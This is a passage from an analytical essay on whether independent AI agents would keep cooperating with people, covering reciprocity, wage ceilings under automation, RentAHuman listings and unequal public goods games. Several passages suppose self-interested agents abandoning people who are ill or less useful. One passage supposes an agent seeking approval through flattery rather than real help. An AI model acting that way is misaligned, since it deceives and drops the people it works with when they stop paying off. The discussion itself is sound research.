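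Nobody has established that plants with plenty of nitrogen stopped punishing unhelpful bacteria, though Bedwell and colleagues list it as one possibility. Other plants may have crowded out the clover in fertilised soil, leaving fewer roots for the bacteria to live in, or other bacteria may have crowded out the helpful ones. However, *How do less‐expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?* cites models in which soil nitrogen makes almost no difference to how helpful rhizobia become. Those models assume that plants can reliably punish even slightly inferior strains, which few researchers have observed. The paper also cites a field study in which farming methods had little effect on the partnership, though the methods differed in more than the amount of nitrogen.

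The clover kept the same bacterial partners, but they became scarcer and gave less, which left the plants worse off without fertiliser. Something similar could happen between AI agents and people. If agents needed human work less and stopped paying more for good work, people would have less reason to do it well, and human partners would lose more value than they would from better machines alone. People could respond much faster than soil bacteria, by doing either better or worse work.

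### The banker's paradox

In 1996, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, described what they called the banker's paradox. Banks prefer to lend to people who are likely to repay, and those are often the people who need a loan least. Anyone who helps others to get something in return has the same reason to turn away people who are ill, injured or starving, just when they need help most.

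A small calculation shows how much depends on whether the person can be replaced. Suppose a friend falls ill, and nursing them costs you 3 and gives them an even chance of recovery. Once well, the friend would be worth 2 a round to you, with a continuation probability of 0.9, which comes to 20 in all. The expected return on nursing them is 10, well above the cost. Now suppose you have room for only one friend, and a healthy stranger would give you 1.9 a round. Saving your friend adds 0.1 a round, or 1 in all, and an even chance of that is worth 0.5. If s is the chance of recovery, v what the friend gives and v′ what the substitute gives, then help pays when

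s(v − v′)/(1 − δ) > c.

Illness makes s smaller and often makes c larger, so the people in most trouble are the worst investments. But a friend who gave only 1 a round would be worth nursing if nobody else could give the same thing, since the expected return would be 5. In this example, being hard to replace matters more than how much a friend gives. Tooby and Cosmides argued that people therefore gain by having qualities that others value and cannot easily find elsewhere.

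Some organisms have become almost impossible for their partners to replace. The nectar that bullhorn acacias feed to the ants that defend them contains virtually no sucrose, and Hammerstein and Noë report that the ants have lost the ability to digest sucrose. The trees lack the chemical defences that other acacias have in their leaves, so each partner now depends heavily on the other. An organism can also become hard to replace by harming its partner. The crustacean *Cymothoa exigua* enters a fish, makes the fish's tongue waste away, then attaches to the stub and serves as a tongue. Once the tongue is gone, the fish is better off with the parasite than without it.

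Slow judgement can also protect a partner in difficulty. Hammerstein and Noë think monkeys and apes rarely keep exact accounts of favours. Instead, each encounter slightly shifts an animal's attitude to its partner, and such attitudes may last for life. Someone who has been a good friend for years can then be ill for a month without losing much standing. Market theory predicts that choosers will react about as fast as supply and demand usually change. If partners' usefulness to AI agents changed from month to month, agents that reviewed their partners monthly would do better than loyal ones, and a person in difficulty would have little time to recover.

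An AI agent's dependence on humans as a group might not protect any particular person. A cleaner fish needs clients, but it can usually do without any one of them. Similarly, an agent that relied on people to repair its hardware could still abandon a technician who fell ill, as long as others were available.

### How people treat AI partners

People's willingness to help matters to an AI agent as well as their ability, and some experiments suggest that people are less willing to help machines than to help each other. Psychologists call this the "machine penalty". In 2021 experiments by Jurgis Karpus and colleagues, people expected an AI to cooperate as much as a human would, but cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, describe this as reciprocity with unequal obligations. They also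 report a 2019 experiment in which some participants were misled about whether their partner was human. Bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but the advantage disappeared when people knew they were playing a bot.

To study why people defect, Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2024), in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, had 402 people play the prisoner's dilemma with partners labelled as humans or bots and predict each partner's choice. Players who defect when they expect the partner to defect may only be protecting themselves, but those who defect when they expect cooperation are exploiting the partner. People cooperated with humans 52% of the time and with AIs 49%, a gap that chance could explain. But 40.6% of the defections against AIs were exploitative, compared with 29.5% of those against humans. This means people exploited their partner in about 21%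 of their choices against AIs and 14% of those against humans. The labels also gave each partner a gender, and exploitation was most common against AIs labelled female.

An AI that judged people only by how often they cooperated would hardly distinguish cautious people from exploiters. The difference would matter to an agent deciding whether to be generous, since its generosity would give some people a reason to defect. An agent could win over a merely cautious person by showing that it was reliable, but the same approach would make it a better target for an exploiter.

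In one group experiment, labelling a bot as an AI rather than a human made no detectable difference to how much people contributed. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, put participants in groups of three humans and one bot, and told some groups that the bot was human. In each of ten rounds, members chose how much of 100 tokens to put into a common pool, which was multiplied by 1.5 and shared equally among the four. Among the 236 people analysed, any effect of the AI label was smaller than 5 tokens. But participants saw only the group's total, so they could not tell how much the bot had given. People may treat AIs differently only when they know which acts are the AI's, and an AI agent choosing partners would usually be dealing with people who know which acts are its own.

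Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, found that a little conversation could make people much more cooperative. In their lab experiment, 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against the language model GPT-5.2. Each player earned 30 points a round if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the cooperator earned nothing. After each round there was an 80% chance of another. People who could not talk to the AI cooperated in 49% of rounds. Those who could chat with it once, before the first round, cooperated in 84%, and those who could chat before every round cooperated in 85%.

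This can decide whether a partner is worth keeping. As a rough guide, if an AI agent always cooperated and its partners cooperated at the rates in the experiment, it would earn 0.49 × 30 = 14.7 points a round with people who had not talked to it and 25.2 with people who had talked to it once. An agent that could get 17 points a round elsewhere would leave the first group and stay with the second.

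With chat before every round, people cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the AI than with another person, although the gap was no longer statistically clear in the last three games. The most common strategy with the AI was to cooperate regardless of its moves, whereas with other people it was tit-for-tat. The AI's predictability helped. It opened with cooperation in at least 90% of games and rarely defected first, and when cooperation broke down, the human had almost always defected.

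Both comparisons call for caution because the sessions in which people chatted with the AI took place in Lancaster, while those without chat and those between two humans took place in Birmingham. Anwar and Georgalos expect this to matter little, because both universities draw on similar students and used the same procedures. They also ran no sessions in which two humans played without talking, so they could not test whether people who cannot talk cooperate less with an AI than with each other. And with an 80% chance of another round, cooperation was in the players' own interest as long as the partner would punish defection. The experiment therefore shows that talking makes people better partners when they stand to gain from cooperating, but not how they would treat an AI they could safely cheat.

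In the conversations, participants who promised an AI that they would cooperate almost always did so, but those who threatened to punish a defection followed through only about half the time.

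## What humans could still supply to advanced AI agents

People may have little of value to offer an advanced AI agent, however willing they are to help. Comparative advantage suggests that they would still have something to sell, but not that anyone would pay much for it.

### Comparative advantage

A party has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less of other output by doing that task than the other party would. The idea comes from David Ricardo, an economist of the early nineteenth century. Suppose an AI agent and a person can each write reports or inspect sites:

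| | Reports per hour | Inspections per hour | Reports given up per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The agent is faster at both writing reports and doing inspections. But it could write two reports in the time it takes to do one inspection, while the person could write only half a report in the time they take to do one. Suppose the agent gives the person one report for each inspection. In an hour, the person does two inspections and receives two reports, one more than they could have written in that time. The agent gives up two reports but saves 12 minutes, in which it writes four, so it gains two.

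The economist Noah Smith makes the same point with dollar figures in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Noahpinion, 2024). Suppose one unit of computing power can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor, or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200 in an hour. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, together they produce $2,200. If the AI sees the patient, they produce $1,000 plus whatever the doctor can produce in work she does less well.

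The agent hires the person only because its own time is limited. If it had computing power left over after doing every job it had a use for, the 12 minutes would be worth nothing to it. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* argues that people stay employed because they are short of time while AI is short of computing power.

### The ceiling on an hour's work

In the example, the agent could trade the person anywhere from half a report to two reports for each inspection. The person would do better writing reports if the agent offered less, and the agent would do better inspecting its own work if the person asked for more. An hour of the person's time saves the agent only 12 minutes, so it is worth at most four reports to the agent.

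More generally, suppose a machine would need α hours to do what a person does in one hour, and an hour of the machine costs r. The person's hourly wage w then has a ceiling:

w ≤ αr.

Here r covers everything the machine uses, including chips, electricity and, for physical jobs, a robot or a vehicle. Comparative advantage determines who does which task, but not how high the ceiling is.

Suppose a person needs $24 a day to live on:

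| Cost of replacing an hour of work | Most the person can earn in 8 hours | Hours of work that pay for one day's living |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $80 | 2.4 |
| $1 | $8 | 24 |
| $0.05 | $0.40 | 480 |

At $1 an hour, the person would have to work day and night to survive. At 5 cents, twenty people working round the clock would together earn enough to keep one of them alive. Yet both sides can still gain from trade in all three cases. Someone with no other use for the hour gains by earning 5 cents, and the employer gains if the person accepts a little less than the machine would cost.

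Even that small gain can disappear, because an agent that hires a person has to explain the job, wait for the result and check it. If this uses 10 cents of machine time per hour of human work, the agent will pay up to $9.90 in the first case and 90 cents in the second. In the third it would lose money even if the person worked for free. In a June 2026 conversation with the economists Alex Imas of Google DeepMind and Phil Trammell of the research group Epoch AI, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that such costs would grow as firms organised production around AIs that think thousands of times faster than people and communicate in forms people cannot read. Trammell agreed, and added that a firm might stop using a person for the last tenth of a job because the person would slow down the whole job or lower its quality.

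The $24 might fall too, since AI could make food and housing cheaper. People would then get by on less if the cost of living fell as fast as the cost of replacing them. It might not fall that fast, because food and housing need land and energy, which AI systems also use.

### What happened to working horses

American farms had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. Since 1890, the number of horses has fallen by about 90% in Europe and about 40% worldwide. Horses never lost their comparative advantage in pulling things, but they needed urban land for their stables and people's time for their care, and both were worth more in other uses once motor vehicles could do the pulling. Smith explains that feed was not the cause, as calories were getting cheaper. The value of a horse's work had a ceiling, as a wage does, and when that ceiling fell below the cost of keeping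 the animal, owners stopped keeping it.

Unlike horses, people benefit from being able to own property, vote and decide how many children to have. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that wages might collapse while most people became much better off, because they would also have income from investments. They wrote this for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work and so has an interest in the conclusion. An AI agent would then be dealing with people as owners, and their abilities would matter little. Whether the agent would respect their ownership depends on bargaining and force.

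Many of the horses left in rich countries are kept for riding and racing, because people enjoy them. Imas argues that a working horse was a means to an end, and nobody minded when a lorry delivered the same load. But if customers value a service partly because a human provides it, a machine that does the same job gives them less.

### Forecasts of wages

*We Won't be Missed* (2025), by Pascual Restrepo, gives the most systematic account of the ceiling. Restrepo is an economist at Yale who also sits on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic. He assumes that developers achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning that computers can do any useful work given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, as is probably true of producing food and energy or doing science.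 He calls other work supplementary, and suggests hospitality, crafts and even judging as examples.

Restrepo explains why AIs would not leave some of the bottleneck tasks to people for long, even though Ricardo's principle might seem to imply that they would. The work done by AIs would grow with computing power, while the work done by people would stay the same and hold everything else back. It would then be worthwhile to use computing power on the human tasks too. People could still do these tasks alongside the machines, but an hour of their work would be worth only the computing power it saved. Wages would level off while output kept growing, so workers' share of income would shrink towards zero.

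That point may be a long way off. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and a human brain between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains would then perform at least 80,000 times as many operations as the computers, though the number of operations is a poor measure of their usefulness. Restrepo also cites a long-run estimate of 10⁵⁴ for computers, and all human brains together would provide a negligible fraction of that.

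Restrepo concludes that total wages would nevertheless be at least as high as before AGI, although some workers could earn less. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce, so a competitive market would have to pay them at least that much to keep them from doing so. He accepts that the argument fails if production also depends on other scarce resources, because the zone would have to compete for them with the AI economy.

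Matthew Barnett's Epoch AI article *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) starts from scarce resources. He guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that human wages will fall below what people need to survive within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100 years. He treats AGI as a huge increase in the supply of labour. In his model, output is proportional to LᵃKᵇWᶜ, where L is labour, K is equipment and buildings, W is land, and the exponents add up to 1. If only L grows, by a factor of n, wages change by a factor of nᵃ⁻¹. With a = 0.6, a thousandfold increase in labour would turn a wage of $10 into about 63 cents.

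Wages fall much more slowly if equipment grows as fast as labour and only land is fixed, because they then change by a factor of n⁻ᶜ. With c = 0.1, a thousandfold increase in both labour and equipment halves wages, and technical progress that doubled productivity would offset the loss. Wages would fall from $10 to 5 cents only after about a 10²³-fold expansion. Barnett's case for a crash within decades therefore depends on AIs multiplying much faster than factories, roads and railways, and his longer-run case depends on technical progress running out. He expects AI research to keep wages up for some time, and calls his guess for the first 20 years "somewhat low".

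Smith's disagreement with Barnett is narrower than his title suggests. When he republished the post in 2026, he stressed that he had claimed only that well-paid work might last. His argument needs a limit that applies to AI but not to people. Computing power is such a limit, but energy is not, since people need it too. Smith accepts that if energy were all it took to make more AI, the owners of AI could bid up its price until people could not afford food. He doubts this will happen, because the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have changed little. Even so, he favours laws to stop data centres from using too much energy and land. Critics think the textbook model rests on simplifying assumptions that strong AI would break. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to his original post, makes this argument.

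Smith also argues that computing power will always be scarce enough to matter. As society gets richer, it will pay more for AI's best uses, so diverting AI to lesser uses will cost more. He therefore expects r in the ceiling αr to rise. Restrepo expects r to settle at a fixed level, and Barnett expects the value of an extra worker, whether human or AI, to fall eventually.

So far, r has risen in at least one respect. Patel notes that renting an H100, a widely used AI chip, costs more than it did three years ago. But α has fallen much faster. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that since 2023 the price of a given level of AI performance has dropped about thirteenfold a year on tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. That price corresponds to αr, so it already includes any rise in the cost of chips. At that pace, work that costs $10 an hour to replace today would cost about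 6 cents an hour to replace in two years. But the tests do not cover physical work, and α cannot fall forever.

In the meantime, the best AI is scarce. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million of the most advanced agents at once. That would be fewer than one for every 20 of the world's 3.5 billion or so workers, though an agent can work day and night. The same chips could run billions of agents based on smaller, more efficient models, and people in routine jobs would have to compete with those.

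The economists also disagree about whether people will keep machines out of some jobs. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh treat wages as the outcome of a race between automation, which takes tasks away from workers, and investment in new equipment, which makes the remaining tasks more valuable. In one simulation, machines take over every task within 20 years, and wages rise slightly before collapsing. In another, full automation takes five years and wages collapse after about three. In a third, a burst of automation depresses wages, but they recover once investment catches up and labour becomes scarce again. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises the simulations, adds that wages can fall if automation goes too fast, even if it is never complete.

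Korinek and Suh also consider what they call nostalgic jobs, such as priest and judge, which a society might reserve for people even after machines could do them. *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share* quotes their finding that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even when full automation was possible. Restrepo thinks people may go on doing some supplementary work, but that it cannot make wages grow, because customers would switch once people cost more than the computing power that would replace them. He assumes that enough computing power can make up for the lack of a human touch. His example is a team of the world's best therapists that is available at any hour, knows you perfectly and never gets tired. The wages of priests and judges therefore depend on whether societies would turn down such an offer and could afford to keep paying people instead.

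Wages can rise even as workers' share of income falls. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries, workers' share is above the level at which wages would be highest, so further automation should raise wages. They attribute 16% of the growth in real American wages between 1954 and 2019 to the fall in workers' share. Their evidence comes from economies in which machines still needed workers, so it supports optimism about the next stages of automation more than about the final ones.

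### Physical work and local knowledge

These forecasts treat human work as one thing, but an AI agent dealing with people on its own behalf would seek particular things from them. Machines could eventually provide some of these, and the ceiling applies to those. Others are scarce because a law or someone's preference excludes machines.

Physical work belongs to the first kind and is the clearest case of something an agent would want for itself. An agent running on a distant server cannot pick up a parcel, plug in a cable or repair the chips and power lines it depends on. Restrepo and Barnett both assume that machines will learn to do these things, and once they do, a person can charge no more than the cost of a robot.

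That cost depends on how busy the robot is. If a robot costs $20,000 a year and works 5,000 hours, each hour costs $4. If the only jobs within reach take up 100 hours a year, each hour costs $200. So a person who already lives in the place and can do many kinds of jobs would stay competitive longest where the work is rare and varied. But this work would suit people who need some extra money better than people who need a living, because there is little of it in any one place.

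People also know local facts, such as whether a shop is really open or which official answers letters. Cameras and sensors could collect some of this, but residents learn it in the course of their daily lives. An agent that acts in the physical world would need this knowledge for its own purposes, and would keep needing it because the facts change. But information is easy to copy, so a resident may sell a fact only once even if a thousand agents need it. Income from local knowledge therefore need not grow with the number of agents.

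Only people can supply data about their own tastes, health and habits. An agent would mostly want such data to sell to people, persuade them or look after them. If people had little money or influence, an agent acting in its own interest would have less reason to learn what they like.

### Judgement that fails differently

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues, against Restrepo, that human checking will be the lasting bottleneck, because doing the work will become cheap but checking its quality will stay expensive. It adds that an economy that used more and more AI labour without enough human oversight would fill up with output that only looked useful.

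A person who makes more mistakes than an AI agent can still be a valuable checker if their mistakes are different. Suppose an agent gets 1 answer in 100 wrong, and a copy of the agent repeats nine in ten of its mistakes. If the copy checks the work, 0.9% of all answers are still wrong and undetected. A person who is wrong one time in ten, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, leaves only 0.1%. The person would also dispute about a tenth of the correct answers, which would then need another look. Someone who was wrong half the time would still catch half the agent's errors, but would also dispute half its correct answers. Hendrycks's jury of toddlers fails for this reason, since different mistakes are of little use when the checker is mostly guessing.

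An AI agent could want this kind of help because its own mistakes would have consequences for it. But it could get the same help from an AI with a different design and training data, if the two made different enough errors. People would keep an advantage only in work they could follow at the speed the agent needed. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems (2026)*, a review of research on AI agents, recommends experiments on whether supervisors notice planted errors, and on how their performance changes when they are tired or watching several agents at once. The results would help to show whether people's judgement is worth buying.

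### Signatures and consent

Imas points out that people pay a lawyer partly to take responsibility for the work, and that licensing rules keep humans in some professions whether or not they do the job better. An agent might need a person to sign a lease, open a bank account or certify a building. As long as the law requires a person, computing power can't replace them, so the ceiling αr does not apply and the person could in principle charge up to what the deal is worth to the agent.

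But a signature takes seconds, and one person could sign for thousands of agents. If many people offered to sign, competition would lower the price. The signature has value only because a court can hold the signer responsible, so someone with no money to lose is a poor guarantor. Trammell calls roles reserved for humans "transitional". He argues that political systems have changed many times, and that AI-run ones would probably outcompete the rest if they became much more efficient. Agents that dealt mainly with other AIs might also replace signatures with another guarantee, such as a deposit that the other side keeps if the deal fails.

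Consent is harder to replace, because nobody else can give a person's consent for them. A landowner can agree to a data centre, a patient can agree to a drug trial, and voters can accept a law. Consent is useful to an agent if acting without it would bring lawsuits, sabotage or the loss of customers. Unless the agent cared about consent for its own sake, it would offer no more for it than it expected to lose by acting without it. A stronger agent would expect to lose less, and one that expected to lose nothing would offer nothing. Judges and elected officials similarly supply legitimacy. Their decisions count because people accept them, so these officials are useful to an agent as long as people who can resist its plans prefer to obey a human.

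### Company and approval

People pay extra for some things because a human made them. Imas described an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print made by a person or an AI. When there was only one copy, they bid much more for the human's print. When there were 500 copies, they bid much less for the human's print, but the number of copies didn't affect bids for the AI's. Imas takes this to mean that buyers want a connection with the artist. If he is right, mass production would destroy what they were paying for, which helps keep this kind of work scarce.

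Imas thinks a large "relational sector" is possible. It would include doctors who leave all their paperwork to AI but still deliver diagnoses in person, as long as patients will pay more for that. Trammell expects the sector's share of spending to be small. He suggests a Mongolian economist in 1400 might have predicted that people with enough horses, yurts and yogurt would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people found many new things to buy, and singers' share of spending stayed tiny.

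Patel pointed to another difficulty, which is that people buy things from machines but machines have no wish for a human barista. Suppose people spend a fraction h of their income on each other's services and the rest on goods from a fully automated economy. Let T be the income they receive from that economy, as dividends or benefits, and L their wages for serving each other. Then L = h(L + T), which gives

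L = hT/(1 − h).

Every $100 people receive from the automated economy supports $100 of wages if they spend half their income on each other's work, and $25 if they spend a fifth. Without that outside income, people could still work for each other, but they could not go on buying what the machines made. Human company can therefore provide a living for many people only if they, or their customers, already have a claim on what the machines produce.

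Imas said he saw no reason to expect that an independent AI would prefer to deal with humans. Patel went further and argued that selection would work against such a preference, because agents or firms that saved and expanded would outgrow those that spent money on human services. Human approval might be an exception, because developers already train AI models partly on people's ratings, and this might lead an agent to value approval for its own sake. Only people could supply that approval, however cheap computing became. But the agent might find flattery an easier way to win it than real help. And as long as people decide which agents to copy, every agent has a practical reason to seek their approval, which makes it hard to tell whether any agent values it for its own sake.

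### RentAHuman

In February 2026 a website called RentAHuman began letting AI agents hire people directly. An agent can post a task, choose among the applicants and release the payment after seeing proof of the work. The site is an early chance to see what agents would buy from people.

So far, many more people have offered to work than agents have offered to hire. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) reports that 539,000 people had signed up to the site within two weeks. On 20 February it showed 303 public listings, although some of these sought hundreds of workers each. Ninety-nine of the listings came through connections designed for software, under only 28 account identifiers. The 303 listings had drawn 50,953 applications, with a median of 29 each. As in a biological market with many sellers and few buyers, the buyers could be choosy. Some wanted things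 only a person can provide, such as an identity to borrow or an account in a real name, and Mehta and Deshkumar classed these requests as abuse.

*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) is the fullest study of what the site's customers ask for. It covers 779 listings collected on 31 May 2026, all but one from RentAHuman, and excludes advertisements and posts that asked for no human action. Of these listings, 48.5% asked for physical action and 30.9% asked for proof of the worker's identity. The sites labelled 72 listings as posted by an agent or bot. Three-quarters of those asked for physical action, compared with 44.7% of the listings labelled as posted by a human.

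That difference fits the idea that agents mainly lack bodies, but the evidence for it is weak. The 72 listings appeared under only 20 names, so a few busy accounts could have produced the pattern. Thirty of the listings were for research fieldwork, which mostly happens outdoors or on site anyway. YeckehZaare therefore treats the difference as a hypothesis to test on new data.

The labels are also unreliable. In the site's own data from February, all 99 listings that had come through software connections were labelled as posted by humans. Neither a correct label nor a software connection would show that an agent had acted on its own, since a person may have written, approved and paid for the task, and people can use software connections too. Agents still mostly act for human principals, so most of the demand on the site probably comes from people in the end.

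The listings also don't show how much work people did. YeckehZaare collected 779 listings, of which 404 had been cancelled, and the public record doesn't show whether anyone had started those tasks. In the February data, 35 of the 37 listings marked as completed showed no worker hired, because whoever posts a listing can close it at any time. Neither study had data on whether workers delivered, were paid, or were ever hired twice by the same agent.

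RentAHuman's home page now advertises more than 787,000 profiles but gives no figure for agents or finished jobs. The site also offers "human data collection", user testing and people to choose between designs, so it sells human taste as well as physical work. Similar sites have little business. YeckehZaare found no open listings on Human Pages in August, and only four on GoHireHumans. Payment records showing who paid for repeat work, and which agents rehired the same worker without a person's approval, would be much better evidence of whether agents value people as partners.

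## Repeated cooperation between very unequal partners

When an AI agent and a person deal with each other repeatedly, each can respond to how the other behaved. The condition for direct reciprocity, δ > c/b, assumes that both players have the same benefit b and cost c. But a person could hardly hurt a much richer AI agent by withholding help, while the agent could ruin the person. A partner's leverage is how much the other loses if that partner stops cooperating. *Social dilemmas among unequals* (Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues, 2019) calculates how unequal partners can become before reciprocity fails.

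### A public goods game with unequal players

Suppose an independent AI agent and a person depend on the same local power line. In every round each receives an income, called an endowment e, and chooses what fraction x of it to spend on maintenance. Each unit a player spends produces r units of benefit, where r is that player's productivity, and the two share all the benefit equally. They keep whatever they don't spend. The agent's payoff for the round is

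½(r_A e_A x_A + r_H e_H x_H) + (1 − x_A)e_A,

where A stands for the agent and H for the human. The person's payoff has the same form, and with n players each gets 1/n of the benefit instead of half. Hauser and colleagues assume that r lies between 1 and n. Spending then benefits the group, but the spender gets back less than it spent, so in a single round everyone does best by spending nothing.

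Suppose both productivities are 1.6, and the agent receives 75 and the person 25. If both spend everything, the benefit is 160 and each gets 80. The agent gets back 60 of the 75 it spends, so it loses 15 by contributing. It also gets 20 from the person's 25. If the agent stopped contributing, it would save 15 a round, but the person would stop too, and from the next round the agent would lose that 20 a round. At δ = 0.9, it can expect to save 150 over ten rounds and lose 180 over nine, so it does better to keep contributing.

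Hauser and colleagues proved that everyone can go on contributing everything only if this holds for each player. What a player would lose next round if the others stopped, multiplied by δ, must be at least what the player would save by withholding now. For the agent, that means

δ × ½ r_H e_H ≥ (1 − ½ r_A) e_A.

This condition has the same form as the earlier one, with δb on the left and c on the right, but each player now has its own b and c. The person's condition is easy to satisfy here, because spending 25 costs the person 5 and the agent's contribution brings them 60.

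The proof uses a strategy called Grim, in which a player contributes everything until somebody withholds and then never contributes again. If the threat of Grim cannot keep everyone contributing in full, no milder way of withholding contributions can.

### How rich the agent can be

Rearranging the condition gives the largest endowment the agent can have, relative to the person's, before it does better by withholding:

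e_A/e_H ≤ δ r_H/(2 − r_A).

| Productivity of agent / human | Cost to agent of contributing 1 | Worth to agent of 1 from the human | Limit at δ = 0.9 | Limit as δ approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 / 1.6 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 3.6 times | 4 times |
| 1.9 / 1.3 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 11.7 times | 13 times |
| 1.3 / 1.9 | 0.35 | 0.95 | 2.4 times | 2.7 times |

Cooperation can survive a larger wealth gap when the richer partner is also the more productive one. With equal productivities, the agent keeps contributing only while it has at most 3.6 times as much as the person. If the agent's productivity is 1.9 and the person's is 1.3, the limit rises to 11.7 times. The person's help is then worth a little less to the agent, but the agent gets back 95% of what it contributes, so it has little to gain by withholding.

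Some limit remains in every row, however long the partners expect to stay together. With equal productivities and endowments of 80 and 20, full cooperation gives the agent 80, the same as it would have by keeping its endowment. If it were any richer, it would be better off if neither contributed, and a longer relationship would only prolong the loss. Hilbe makes this point in Nautilus' *How Inequality Imperils Cooperation* (2020) with a more extreme split, in which someone who already has 99% of the wealth has no incentive to cooperate with the owner of the other 1%.

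In the same interview, Hilbe warns against reading r as everyday productivity. It measures only how effectively a player's spending produces something the group shares. An investment banker can earn a great deal but do little for the common good. Likewise, an AI agent could be much better than people at trading or writing software and still have a low r. In that case, the higher limit would not apply to it.

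Moderate inequality can even help cooperation. With productivities of 1.9 and 1.3, equal endowments allow full cooperation only if δ is at least 0.37, because the less productive player is tempted to withhold. If the more productive player's endowment is about 2.2 times the other's, a δ of 0.17 is enough, because the less productive player has less to save by withholding and more to lose if the other stops cooperating.

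The limit applies to contributing everything, so an agent beyond it could still contribute something. Suppose the agent has 1,000, the person has 10, and both productivities are 1.6. At δ = 0.9, the agent would still have reason to contribute up to 36 a round in return for the person's 10. If it contributed 36, the person would end the round with 36.8 instead of 10, and the agent with 1,000.8 instead of 1,000. If it contributed only 10, the person would end with 16 and the agent with 1,006. Cooperation therefore shrinks to the scale of the poorer partner's resources. When the agent contributes 36, it gains only 0.8, which the trouble of dealing with the person could easily cancel.

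Whether people gain leverage by acting together depends on how the benefits are shared. If ten people joined the agent in the game and every productivity stayed at 1.6, the agent could have only about 1.5 times as much as each of them, because it would share the benefit of its spending with ten others. But some benefits do not shrink for each person as more people enjoy them. If every unit spent still brought each participant 0.8, the agent could have up to 3.6 times as much as all ten people combined.

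### When the agent would contribute anyway

The limit rises steeply as the agent's productivity approaches 2. At 1.99, with the person's at 1.3, the agent could be 117 times as rich. At 2, the agent gets back everything it contributes. At 2.2, it gets back 1.10 for every unit, so it does best to contribute everything whatever the person does. Reciprocity is then no longer needed, and Hauser and colleagues leave this case out because the game is no longer a dilemma. The person also gets 1.10 for every unit the agent contributes, even if they contribute nothing. Withholding contributions to put pressure on the person would now reduce the agent's own payoff.

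The same thing happens when one player gets most of the benefit, a case Hauser and colleagues also analyse. With a productivity of 1.6, an agent that got more than 62.5% of the benefit would recover more than it spent. An agent that used most of the electricity would therefore maintain the power line by itself, and its neighbours would keep their supply.

*Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games* (2026) studies players who keep reconsidering whether to contribute. It shows that in a public goods game like this one, how often each player contributes in the long run depends on its own costs and returns, not on the other players' choices. Apart from random changes, a player whose productivity exceeds the size of the group contributes more than half the time, and the more it has at stake, the more often it contributes.

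Hauser and colleagues also exclude games with a threshold, where the benefit arrives only once total spending reaches a certain level. Suppose a repair costs 50, the person can spare 10, and the repaired line is worth 60 to the agent. The agent gains 20 by paying the remaining 40, even if the two never meet again. *Cooperation and coordination in heterogeneous populations* (Wang, Couto and colleagues, 2023) studies how unequal players behave in such games.

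Someone with nothing to contribute can also benefit from other players' reciprocity. Hauser and colleagues give an example with three players, whose productivities are 2.9, 1.5 and 1.1, and a δ of 0.5. If all three have equal endowments and contribute everything, each gets 0.61 of the group's total endowment. If the most productive player has four-fifths of the endowment, the next has one-fifth and the third has none, each gets 0.87, including the third. The first two keep contributing because each could punish the other. People without income could benefit in a similar way from things that AI agents maintained for one another's sake.

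All of these cases depend on a shared benefit that the agent cannot keep to itself. If the agent with a productivity of 2.2 could build an equally productive private power supply, it would get 2.20 for each unit instead of 1.10, and it would stop contributing to the shared line even without any conflict with the person.

### Which strategies last

If the condition is met, players who all expect full cooperation can sustain it. To see whether players would reach full cooperation, Hauser and colleagues simulated pairs who began by never contributing. In each step, one player compared its strategy with a randomly chosen alternative, and the higher the alternative's payoff, the more likely the player was to switch. Players remembered only the last round and occasionally did the opposite of what they intended.

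Grim did badly in these conditions because a single mistake ended cooperation for good. Win-stay, lose-shift did sustain cooperation. A player using it contributes everything if all players contributed the same fraction in the last round, and nothing otherwise. After a mistake, both players withhold for one round and then resume contributing.

This forgiveness weakens the threat, because a player who withholds on purpose also loses only one round of cooperation. In the example with 75 and 25 and equal productivities, the agent would save 15 by withholding once and then lose 5, because it would keep its own 75 instead of getting 80 from cooperation. For win-stay, lose-shift, the limits at δ = 0.9 fall from 3.6 to about 1.9 times, and from 11.7 to about 6.2 times. An AI agent dealing with people who make mistakes might therefore stop making full contributions well before it reached the limits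 in the table.

In the simulations, equally productive players contributed most when they had equal endowments. With productivities of 1.9 and 1.3, contributions peaked when the more productive player had the larger endowment, at a ratio close to the 2.2 calculated above. Players never established cooperation when one had nearly all of the endowment. These patterns held when players could contribute part of their endowment or use strategies with longer memories, although there was somewhat less cooperation overall with longer memories.

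### The experiment with five kinds of pair

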